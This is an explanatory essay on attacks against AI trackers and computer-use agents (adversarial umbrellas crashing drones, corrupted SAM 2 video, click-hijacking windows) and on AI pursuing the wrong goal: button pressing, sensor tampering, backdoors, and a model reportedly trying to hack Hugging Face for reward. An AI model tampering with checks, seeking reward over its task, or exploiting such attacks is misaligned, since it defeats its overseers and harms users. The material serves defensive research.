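The driver of the silver car may not want to be followed. If the driver breaks the taxi's tracking, the taxi pulls over and asks its passenger what to do. The driver does better if the taxi keeps its goal but applies it to another object, because then nobody in the taxi knows that anything is wrong. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on drones, video trackers and programs that click through websites.

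### A drone that judges distance by the size of a box

Many camera drones can follow a person on their own. The user draws a box around the person, a tracker keeps the box on them, and the drone steers so that the box stays in the centre of the picture and keeps its original size. The drone uses that size as a measure of distance. An object of height s at distance d appears in the picture with height

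p = f × s / d

where f depends on the lens. If the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box is as big as before.

A drone can follow a person by keeping the tracker's box at a fixed size, but this only works while the box stays around the person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that make a tracker shrink its box onto a small part of the umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the drone responds to the smaller box as if the person had moved away, and comes closer. It still has the goal of keeping its target at a fixed size, but its target is now part of the umbrella.

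The same geometry gives the distance at which the drone stops. Let d₀ be the original distance, λ the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person, and r the size of the box divided by the size of the umbrella. The drone stops when the box looks as big as the person did at the start, which happens at

d = λ × r × d₀.

If the umbrella is as tall as the person and the box covers half its height, a drone that was following from 12 metres stops at 6. If that fraction keeps falling as the drone gets nearer, the drone may not stop before it reaches the umbrella.

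Xie and colleagues first tested the umbrellas on four trackers whose inner workings they knew, with the same person and place as in the videos they had used to design the patterns. For safety, someone carried the drone instead of flying it, moving it forward until the box was back to its original size. The runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs had started closer than that. Getting within half a metre, close enough for a crash, is a better test. Two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box got the drone that close every time, and the four simpler ones never did.

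They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked. One of the umbrellas affected all three. It pulled a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never made it crash. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of them, so the pattern mattered, not just hiding the person.

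A spoof can fool a tracker without looking like the referent to a person. Xie and colleagues also digitally added a photograph of the target to the umbrella in recorded video. On a score that averages success over stricter and looser criteria, the photograph got 36.0% and the best patterns got 53.6%. With a new person in a new place, the figures were 12.6% and 34.0%. Bystanders are unlikely to notice the spoof, since only ten of 200 people picked the umbrella as the most suspicious when comparing it with eight ordinary ones. The drone's operator is more likely to notice, because the controller shows the box shrinking onto the umbrella. But in one flight the Mini was moving forward at 5 metres a second, which leaves about two seconds to react.

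### Why the consistency checks failed

Xie and colleagues tested three existing defences, which all look for tracker output that doesn't make sense. PercepGuard checks whether the box has changed shape and moved as a pedestrian's would over the last ten frames. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate person detector and a program that estimates body pose. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers. The last column shows the results after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to satisfy the check as well.

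| Defence | No attack | Original attack | Adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES seems to do fairly well even against the adapted attack, but an ordinary umbrella also set it off 66.3% of the time. An operator who ignored those false alarms would ignore the real ones too. The third defence, VisionGuard, looks for jerky movement by the drone itself. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every setting, even those that set off alarms during normal following.

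PercepGuard and VOGUES use only the tracker's camera, so anyone who controls what that camera sees can try to fool the tracker and the check together. The attack lost little of its strength when it did this. A laser rangefinder would be harder to fool with a printed pattern. If the tracker's box implies that the person is still 12 metres away and the rangefinder measures 5, one of them is wrong, and the drone should stop approaching until it has worked out which.

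### Pushing SAM 2 towards distractors

An attacker who can alter the video before it reaches the tracker doesn't need a physical object such as an umbrella. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) changed video faintly to make SAM 2.1 lose its target. Like DAM4SAM, the attack looks for distractors in SAM 2's rejected masks, but it makes the tracker more likely to select those regions.

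The attack requires full knowledge of the tracker's network. Gebremedhin and colleagues tried it on 104 clips of 100 frames each. In one version, they applied the same change to every frame, altering each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In the other, they altered only the first frame, by at most 4 steps. The table gives the overall quality score, followed by what the tracker did in the frames where the target was visible.

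| Condition | Quality | On the target | On the wrong region | Wrongly reported absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 83.6 | 98.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Every frame altered | 42.0 | 73.4% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Only the first frame altered | 7.6 | 25.0% | 9.3% | 65.7% |

Altering only the first frame did far more damage than altering every frame. SAM 2 keeps the first frame in memory permanently, so it compares every later frame with a corrupted record of its target.

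The tracker lost its target more often than it moved to something else, despite the paper's title, and losing the target is the better failure for a robot. The paper counts any mask that misses the target completely as a "wrong region", so the region need not contain another object. Still, the attack made the tracker land on a wrong region about 14 to 16 times as often. With every frame altered, the tracker was on a wrong region 18.4% of the time in underwater clips chosen for their distractors and 4.5% of the time in a more general collection, so a crowded scene gives an attacker more ways to mislead the tracker.

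Trackers with better memory rules were still vulnerable. DAM4SAM resisted the first-frame attack best, but its quality still dropped sharply. Changes designed to attack one of these trackers also worked on the others, which is unsurprising because they all run on the same SAM 2.1 network.

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defences and recomputed the attack against each, as a determined attacker would. One defence gives less weight to memories in which the tracker had low confidence. The other retrains part of the network on attacked videos. The table gives quality, followed by the share of frames in which the tracker was on the wrong region.

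| Defence | Every frame altered | Only the first frame altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.0 / 10.8% | 7.6 / 9.3% |
| Less weight for doubtful memories | 47.6 / 9.5% | 10.1 / 10.6% |
| Retraining | 51.5 / 9.0% | 12.9 / 3.5% |
| Both | 53.2 / 8.5% | 13.3 / 4.5% |

Retraining cut the number of frames in which the tracker marked the wrong region by more than half in the first-frame attack, which is useful for keeping a robot away from other people's cups. But the tracker still lost its target most of the time. A camera that digitally signs each frame might be a better defence against this attack, because the tracker could then reject altered video. Signing would not stop the umbrella attack, because the umbrella is physically in front of the camera and the video is unaltered.

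### When the page changes before the click

A *computer-use agent* is a program that operates websites and applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its referent is often a button. The agent takes a screenshot, a model works out what to click, and the agent sends the click. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, point out that such agents generally plan from the screenshot and don't look again before they act. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the delay between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2.

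A page can change on its own between the moment an agent looks at it and the moment it clicks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes an agent that chose the right spot to click on a moving balloon but missed by 84 pixels because the balloon moved while the model was reasoning. An attacker can deliberately change the page during this delay so that the click lands on something else.

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap and have dealt with it in file systems for decades. A program checks that it may write to the file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. Between those two steps, someone makes the name lead to a different file. The standard remedy is to open the file first, then check and write through that open connection, which stays with the same file even if the name later leads to another.

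Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault for agents that use a web browser. Let a be the action, and let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the page when the agent looks and when it acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

The agent issues exactly the action it planned, but the action now applies to something else.

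### Coordinates and element identifiers

Some agents click on screen coordinates, such as "140 across, 247 down". This ties the goal to a place, so the click lands there even if the button has moved, much as the robot arms kept reaching for where the salad dressing used to be. Other agents name an element in the page's underlying code, such as the button with a particular identifier. The goal is then tied to that element, so the click follows the button if it moves and usually fails if the button is gone.

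Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they had built and five tasks on real websites. The pages changed in three different ways:

| What changes | Example | Click on a coordinate | Action on an identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the "Enter" button | Lands on the pop-up | Still refers to "Enter" |
| Content behind an unchanged element | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, and the agent may spend at most $600 | Buys at $700 | Buys at $700 |
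| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | The site rejects it | The site rejects it |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, handled all five layout changes because they act on page elements, but they failed the other nine cases. How an agent acts mattered more than what it can see. Midscene takes in the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, and it failed every case.

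These failures are not equally serious. In two of the real-website tasks, the agent had to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin, which changes every few seconds, and a slightly outdated report counted as a failure. Buying a $700 ticket on a $600 budget is a real loss. The agent presses the right button, but the user asked for a ticket at no more than $600, and the offer behind the button has been swapped. Checking the button's identifier wouldn't detect the swap. When a password expires, nothing takes its place, and the main danger is that the agent gets stuck requesting new passwords and letting them expire.

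### Checking again just before the click

Warning the model doesn't help. When Jiang and colleagues added a sentence to one agent's instructions telling it to be careful about page updates, the agent still failed in every case, because the model has finished its reasoning by the time the click lands.

Their own defence works outside the model. While the model plans, the browser logs changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Just before the agent acts, the program reads the log and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, the agent made none of the 14 mistakes in ten runs of each case, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

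A program that cancelled every action would also have a perfect record, so the result must be weighed against needless stops. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, can set off the check. On a busy news page, the agent might seldom click anything. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished. If the model always takes longer than a one-time password lasts, the agent can't log in unless it becomes faster.

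A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the final check and the click. If the planning time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds, an attacker who changes the page at a well-chosen moment would hit the gap with probability 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, Jiang and colleagues hit it 2 times in 1,000 trials by changing the page at a fixed moment and 3 times in 1,000 at a random one. The risk to one user is small, but an attack on a page that 100,000 agents visit could still succeed against 200 or 300 of them.

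Xu studied an attacker who already has a program running on the user's desktop, without administrator rights. Each trial used one of three tricks during the delay. In the first, a new window or notification appeared. A full-screen one caught 30 of Claude's 45 clicks, while smaller ones caught none. In the second, a hidden window came to the front over the "Place Order" button. It caught all 45 of Claude's clicks, 57.8% of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. The rates for GPT-4o and Qwen were lower only because those models click slightly lower on the screen and Xu had placed the window for Claude. In the third, the web page changed invisibly so that the same click sent the order form to the attacker. This worked every time on Claude and Qwen and 91.1% of the time on GPT-4o.

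The models had read their screenshots correctly, so better vision alone wouldn't have saved them. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot right before the click and runs three checks, any of which can stop the action:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point with the same square in the first screenshot. The action stops if their similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical.
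2. It compares the rest of the screen, and stops if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
3. It compares the lists of open windows, and stops if there is a new one whose title contains a word such as "alert" or "security".

Together, the checks take less than 0.1 seconds. With Claude as the model, they stopped all 180 trials of the first two tricks. One check isn't enough. For example, only the first check caught the hidden window, because that window changed only the area around the click and was already on the list of windows when the agent first looked.

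The defence stopped the invisible change in only one trial out of 45, and that was due to an unrelated animation. It compares two screenshots, so it can't detect a change that doesn't appear on the screen. It may also miss some visible changes. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. Changing a ticket price from $500 to $700 alters a single digit, which takes up far less space than that. Unless the price is right next to the button, the agent would probably still buy the ticket.

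Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A video playing in a corner of the screen would easily change more than 0.2% of the pixels.

A defence that monitors from inside the browser can't detect a window from another program, and one that compares screenshots can't detect a change in the page's code. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's structure to cover both gaps.

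Payments can be checked more directly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that records the recipient and the amount when the user approves a payment, then compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. How or when the page changed doesn't matter, because the system checks the request itself rather than what the page shows. But the designer has to know in advance which details matter. A system that records only the recipient and the amount will miss a changed delivery address.

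Browsers could close the remaining gap themselves. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit an action with a condition, such as "press this button if the price is still $500". The browser would test the condition and press the button in a single step, so the page couldn't change in between.

### What each defence proves

Suppose someone replaces the woman's cup with a perfect duplicate while the robot is charging. The duplicate looks right to the camera. A second kind of sensor, such as a scale, would expose a paper cut-out or a cup of a different weight, but the duplicate weighs the same. A fresh look just before the robot picks it up won't help either, because the swap has already happened. These defences establish less than they seem to:

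| Defence | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second kind of sensor | Two different physical measurements fit the referent | Another object may fit both |
| A fresh check before an irreversible act | The object still has the properties on record | The record may describe the wrong object, or the object may change after the check |
| An identity tag that answers a cryptographic challenge | The tag is nearby | The tag may no longer be on the referent |

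Only the tag can distinguish the woman's cup from the duplicate. It works like this:

1. Someone fixes a small chip to the cup. The chip holds a secret key.
2. When the robot wants to identify the cup, it sends the chip a new random number, the *challenge*.
3. The chip combines the challenge with its key and sends back the result, which doesn't reveal the key.
4. The robot checks that only a chip with that key could have produced the result.

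A copied number plate can fool a camera, but copying a chip's reply doesn't help an attacker because the next challenge will be different. An attacker could instead hide a radio beside the duplicate and relay the challenge to the real chip in another room. The robot can guard against this by timing the reply. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if the real chip is 15 metres further away, the round trip adds at least 100 nanoseconds.

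A correct, prompt reply therefore proves where the chip is but not where the cup is, since someone may have moved the chip to the duplicate. The chip could erase its key when removed, but it would have to detect the removal, for example with a thin wire that breaks. The robot's knowledge of the cup then depends on that wire, another sensor that an attacker can try to fool.

This is still worth having. A camera has to tell the cup apart from anything that might resemble it, whereas the wire only has to register whether someone has broken the bond. The attacker also has to get hold of the cup. If the robot challenges the chip many times a second, the attacker has to move the chip, or extract its key, in the instant between two challenges. None of that is impossible, but it is much harder than buying a matching cup. (The argument assumes that the attacker is an outsider and not the robot itself.)

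The weakest point is probably the first step, attaching the chip. If someone attaches it to the son's cup by mistake, every later check will give the robot strong evidence for the wrong cup. The chip also doesn't detect the cup's condition. If the cup shatters and the chip survives on a shard, it will still respond correctly, so the robot needs its camera to check whether there is still a cup to fetch. If the chip doesn't respond, it may be broken or out of range, so the robot can conclude only that it can't find the cup.

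Tags suit places where someone can prepare the referent in advance. They don't help with the silver car, whose driver won't agree to carry one, but a hospital robot could challenge a chip in a patient's wristband at the bedside, just before unlocking the medicine drawer. If two patients have each other's wristbands, the chip will pass the check even though the wrong patient is wearing it, so the robot should also ask for the patient's name.

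## What a training signal can and cannot point at

The chip on the woman's cup was a defence against outsiders. Suppose engineers also use the chip to train the robot, and reward the robot whenever it brings a cup and the chip answers correctly. In every training run, the right answer comes with the right cup, so the reward fits the goal of bringing the cup and the goal of getting the right answer from the chip equally well. A robot with the second goal could prise off the chip and leave the cup on the counter.

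Robot arms that reach for an object's old location show a simple version of this fault, because the object was always in that location during training. A more capable agent could attach its goal to many more things, including the judgement of the person who trains it.

### The strawberry and the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI with the task of getting a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person, User1, puts various objects on the pedestal. A second person, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

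strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The trainers use the button to point the AI at a goal about the strawberry. But the AI could form a goal about any link in the causal chain from the strawberry to the button press. It might make a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or build a small robot that presses the button. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a cruder error, in which the goal is about the webcam's pixels and a picture held up to the lens satisfies it.

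More training data may not help, because the causal links nearest the button predict the labels best. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and User2 makes six mistakes. Five times she takes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and once she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal.

| What the AI takes a positive label to mean | Labels it gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
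| A strawberry is on the pedestal | 6 |
| User2 believes a strawberry is on the pedestal | 1 |
| Something presses the button | 0 |

A model of what presses the button already covers strawberries, since they make User2 press it, but a model of strawberries can't cover banana peels.

Learning algorithms also tend to favour simple explanations, which at first helps keep the goal on strawberries. Specifying which six of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 50 bits, and no useful model of a person is that short. But with a million cases and the same error rate, the list of exceptions takes about 53,000 bits, so a model of User2 may be the shorter explanation. If the AI already has such a model for other reasons, using it adds very little length. Arbital warns that the problem might therefore stay hidden during development, while the AI understands strawberries but not people, and appear only once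 it is more intelligent.

An AI that notices the ambiguity might run experiments. It puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, and User2 presses the button, which counts against "strawberry" as the goal. Then it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty and gets another positive label, which counts against "what User2 believes". These experiments are a sensible way to find out what causes the labels, but they give the wrong answer about the goal because the AI reads every result from the button. Adding a User3 who can overrule false labels only makes the causal chain longer, and the AI could fool or bypass User3 too.

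A particular cup is harder to point at than a strawberry. If User2 mislabeled a plastic strawberry, she could cut it open and correct her label. But if the woman nods whenever the robot brings her father's cup, she will also nod at a perfect duplicate, and examining it more closely won't change her mind.

### Proposed remedies

Arbital discusses three approaches. One, *conservatism*, keeps the AI to plans that closely resemble the ones its trainers labelled as successes. If User1 always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the AI would go to the same supermarket and buy the same brand. This would rule out plastic strawberries, but also most useful new plans, and the AI would be stuck if the supermarket closed. Conservatism also needs a good measure of resemblance. Every success in training ended with a press of the button, so a bad measure could count a plan in which a robot presses the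 button as a close match.

The AI could instead ask its trainers whether they meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words or describe an imaginary case in enough detail for them to judge, because testing an actual plastic strawberry on User2 would repeat the misleading experiment. The AI would also have to describe the alternatives honestly and in terms the trainers understand, which is a hard problem in itself.

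The third approach is to bar the AI from explaining the labels by way of User2. The learning algorithm would look for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and reject any relation that passed through its model of User2 or the force on the button. Arbital objects that the AI might still learn a very complicated property of the object's surface that amounts to "would look like a strawberry to User2". The rule would allow this because it is a property of the object, but a plastic strawberry has it too.

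Arbital suggests researching two possible remedies. An algorithm might cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once it works well enough, or force everything the AI learns about User2 into one part of its model, where engineers can see it. However, the disguised version would still predict the labels better.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through a similar problem in which the target is one particular diamond. An AI guards the diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the model rates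 as good.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or doctor the camera feed. The video would look perfect, so nothing would steer the search away from such a plan.

More sensors would make cheating harder, but the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which every available check still passes. In one extreme case, the AI has built tiny machines that replace the objects in the room and fake the result of almost any experiment. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the crack and produce a yolk.

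Looking for a short series of actions that exposes tampering can fail too. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo and reveal. Tampering that lasted 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, but tampering that lasted 2,100 steps takes 200. Starting from an honest vault, an AI could produce false signs of tampering in little more than 100 steps, so by this test the heavily doctored vault looks safer than the honest one.

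The predictor seems to have the missing information, because it can't predict what a doctored camera will show without taking the doctoring into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

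Two different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* finds where the predictor places the diamond and puts that into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both. People answer the training cases correctly, so the two reporters score the same. If people made even one mistake, the human simulator would score better, just as User2's beliefs predict the button better than strawberries do.

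Better labels help up to a point. Suppose the person who writes the labels staged the tampering herself, so she knows what happened. The camera software has 100 weaknesses that someone might find, and she exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates this observer scores badly. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 still scores well, and it would miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

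Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a possible failure. They find it plausible that the simplest training would produce the direct translator. Their counterexamples show that this training can't be relied on to do so, but they don't show how often it would fail.

### Checking the reason behind a prediction

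A later proposal from the Alignment Research Center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for cases in which the diamond appears safe for an unusual reason. It starts with examples in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault. Researchers would find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's calculations produce a steady image of a diamond in those cases. It might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new prediction of a steady image, the system would check whether π still explains it.

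If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the image stays steady but π no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. A replica that matches the diamond atom for atom should set off the alarm too. A diamond normally lasts because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms, but this swap was an enormous disturbance engineered to leave the same arrangement behind. The replica would still count as the original under Wentworth's information criterion, just as a perfectly rebuilt ship does.

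Real explanations would have many parts, and tampering might account for a few of the training examples. ARC's answer is to choose a small allowance ε and ignore combinations of reasons that explain less than 1 − ε of the training cases. A new case is suspicious if any remaining combination fails to explain it. Suppose the diamond appears safe for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of training cases |
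| --- | --- |
| Nobody tried to steal it | 99.0% |
| The AI stopped a robber | 0.9% |
| Someone tampered with the sensors | 0.1% |

With ε at 0.5%, a combination must explain at least 99.5% of the cases, so it has to include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. The system then flags tampering and accepts a successful defence. With ε at 1%, the first reason alone is enough, so the system flags the defence as well. If the training examples contained no robberies, the system would flag every defence at any value of ε.

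A former ARC researcher develops this point in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. The researcher expected anomaly detection to raise false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. They couldn't settle the disagreement without an algorithm to test.

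ARC's reply is to use the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. Delete half of an honest AI's actions, and the predicted cameras may show an empty vault, but they will agree with each other. Delete half of a tampering AI's actions, and one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. The former researcher likes the idea but gives cases that break it:

- The AI hires people to do the tampering. Half of that plan probably leads to complete tampering or none, so the cameras agree.
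- A robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them. With half of its actions deleted, the AI defends only some of the cameras, so they disagree and the test flags an honest AI.

The explanation can also be too vague to help. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the same researcher, gives the example "a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond". That explanation accounts for the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera feed.

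### Two mechanisms that pass the same test

Even with good explanations, a computer might not be able to tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for any choice of a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), passes because of a coincidence among its factors. If someone used the test as the definition of "prime" and told an AI to find a prime with some rare property, the AI might return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, primes correspond to honest video of a safe diamond and Carmichael numbers to doctored video.

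Better tests can distinguish 561 from a prime. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave remainder 1 or −1 when divided by it could have such a square. Since 67 leaves remainder 67, 561 isn't prime. The example therefore shows that a system could learn a test without learning how to tell apart the things that pass it, but not that telling them apart is ever infeasible. The ARC post reports no known case of two clearly different mechanisms that lack a known efficient test to separate them. Even so, it gives only about a 20% chance that a general rule that such mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

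### Where this work stands

The full proposal does not yet have an algorithm. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is working first on explaining why neural networks perform well at all. Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, gives that wider programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete (*Returning to ARC*).

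A more limited version already works on planted faults. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method for detecting *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. For example, a model may recognise aeroplanes normally but also answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a checkerboard patch. To check a new picture, the method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how much each change affects the model's answers on that picture and on a set of trusted pictures. These effects tend to rise and fall together if the same mechanism produced the answers, but not if the patch produced the answer on the new picture.

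The method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences across seven kinds of attack on image models, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it scored the input with a trigger as more suspicious than the normal input in at least 98% of pairs.

A backdoor is easier to detect than a goal of getting the button pressed, because a backdoor adds a second mechanism beside the normal one. An AI that has always aimed at getting the button pressed has only one mechanism. It brought strawberries in training because that got the button pressed, and it later presses the button itself for the same reason. The former ARC researcher makes a similar point about an AI that behaves well only while it is gaining power, since its eventual betrayal has the same cause as its good behaviour. Comparing new behaviour with trusted behaviour therefore can't reveal a goal that was wrong from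 the start.

### Understanding the goal and having it

Wentworth, who posed the flower problem, describes a more basic difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and they want those things to be real, not just look real. But that picture can be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, though there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in the person's picture. If the woman's father actually drank from a cup that broke years ago, "the cup my father drank from" doesn't pick out anything on the counter, however well the robot understands her.

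A commenter replied that this is different from the problem of giving an AI the right goal. After a long conversation, you and an alien could agree on exactly what human happiness is, and the alien may still not care about it at all. Wentworth agreed that a shared concept isn't enough. He treats specifying what we want precisely enough as part of the pointers problem, and getting an AI to follow that specification as a separate problem.

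The distinction matters more now that VLMs can recognise a strawberry and explain how a real one differs from a plastic one. Such a model may need very little teaching about strawberries, but the training signal still has to make it act on the strawberry rather than the button.

### An agent that followed its partner

Experiments have shown agents pursuing the wrong thing even when the right information was available to them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) examines an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often spent part of the episode with an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

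Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed this partner, steering skilfully around obstacles while its score kept falling, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The trained agent received its past rewards as input, so it could in principle have detected the mistake and started exploring.

Every reward in training was correct, and the agent got no reward specifically for following the expert. It still ended up with the wrong goal, because following the expert earned much the same reward as visiting the right spheres. The training also included a separate exercise in predicting the expert's position, which may have made the expert especially prominent to the agent.

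This failure differs from the one Arbital predicts. The partner was a guide that happened to be reliable, not a later link in the chain between the spheres and the reward. An agent whose goal was the reward itself, the equivalent of the button, would have abandoned the bad partner after the first few losses. The experiment shows that a goal can attach to something that accompanies the target, but it doesn't show that goals move towards the signal as agents become more capable.

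### The yellow gem and the red line

Earlier in 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported a simpler case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents mostly went to the gem. The line had always been yellow in training, so the reward was the same whether the goal was the colour or the shape. A person who saw only the training mazes couldn't have told which was meant, much like the listener who sees someone point at a pencil and say "tove".

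*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that which channel they used was arbitrary. Pure yellow shows up in the red and green channels and pure red only in the red one, so an agent that relies on green can find a yellow gem but not a red line. Its choice of the gem need not mean that it cares more about colour than shape. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could change which object an agent preferred.

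An engineer who trains two kitchen robots on identical data could get one that follows the cup's colour and another that follows its shape. Both would pass the same tests in training, and the engineer would learn little about the second robot by testing the first on new cups.

These mazes don't test the strawberry problem, because the agents had no way to fool a labeller or press a reward button. Arbital's proposed toy test would include a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes, and would let the agent press the button directly. The experiments also don't show how common wrong goals are. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce wrong goals, though they found the partner-following agent by accident.

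Christiano's *Returning to ARC* offers more direct evidence that language models pursue reward. It mentions a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get reward. Christiano argues that penalising such behaviour may teach models to avoid the penalty while still seeking the reward, and that recent evidence has made this look more likely. This is close to Arbital's worry about the button, though he is unsure whether scaling up current training would make models seek reward consistently.

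## Training an agent to stay with its object

No set of labels rules out every wrong goal, but engineers can choose training data and rewards that rule out the most likely ones. A kitchen robot might learn to go where the cup usually stands, to take any white cup, or to keep pursuing whichever cup its tracker has switched to. These faults need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse.

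### Learning to tell individuals apart

Engineers often train a re-identification network with the *triplet loss*, which compares three pictures: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same object, and a negative n that shows a different one. With d as the distance between two pictures' vectors, the loss is

max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

where the margin m is how much further away the negative has to be. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.6, the negative is at 0.7 and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2. The network already ranks the right cup first, but training keeps adjusting it until the gap reaches 0.3 and the loss is zero.

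A wider gap makes it easier to set a threshold for rejecting other cups, but the loss only compares distances within a triplet, so a threshold that works in good light can still fail in poor light. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes a later method that adds a loss to pull each person's pictures towards a common centre. That may help, because it acts on the distances themselves and not just on their order.

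Most triplets soon become useless. Once the network has separated white cups from red ones, a red negative gives zero loss, so the network learns nothing more from it. It needs *hard negatives*, different objects that it still places close to the anchor. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe filled each training batch with four pictures of each of 32 people (*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, 2017). They matched every picture with the least similar picture of the same person and the most similar picture of anyone else in the batch. At a margin of 0.2, this scored 65.3 mAP, compared with 41.7 for random triplets.

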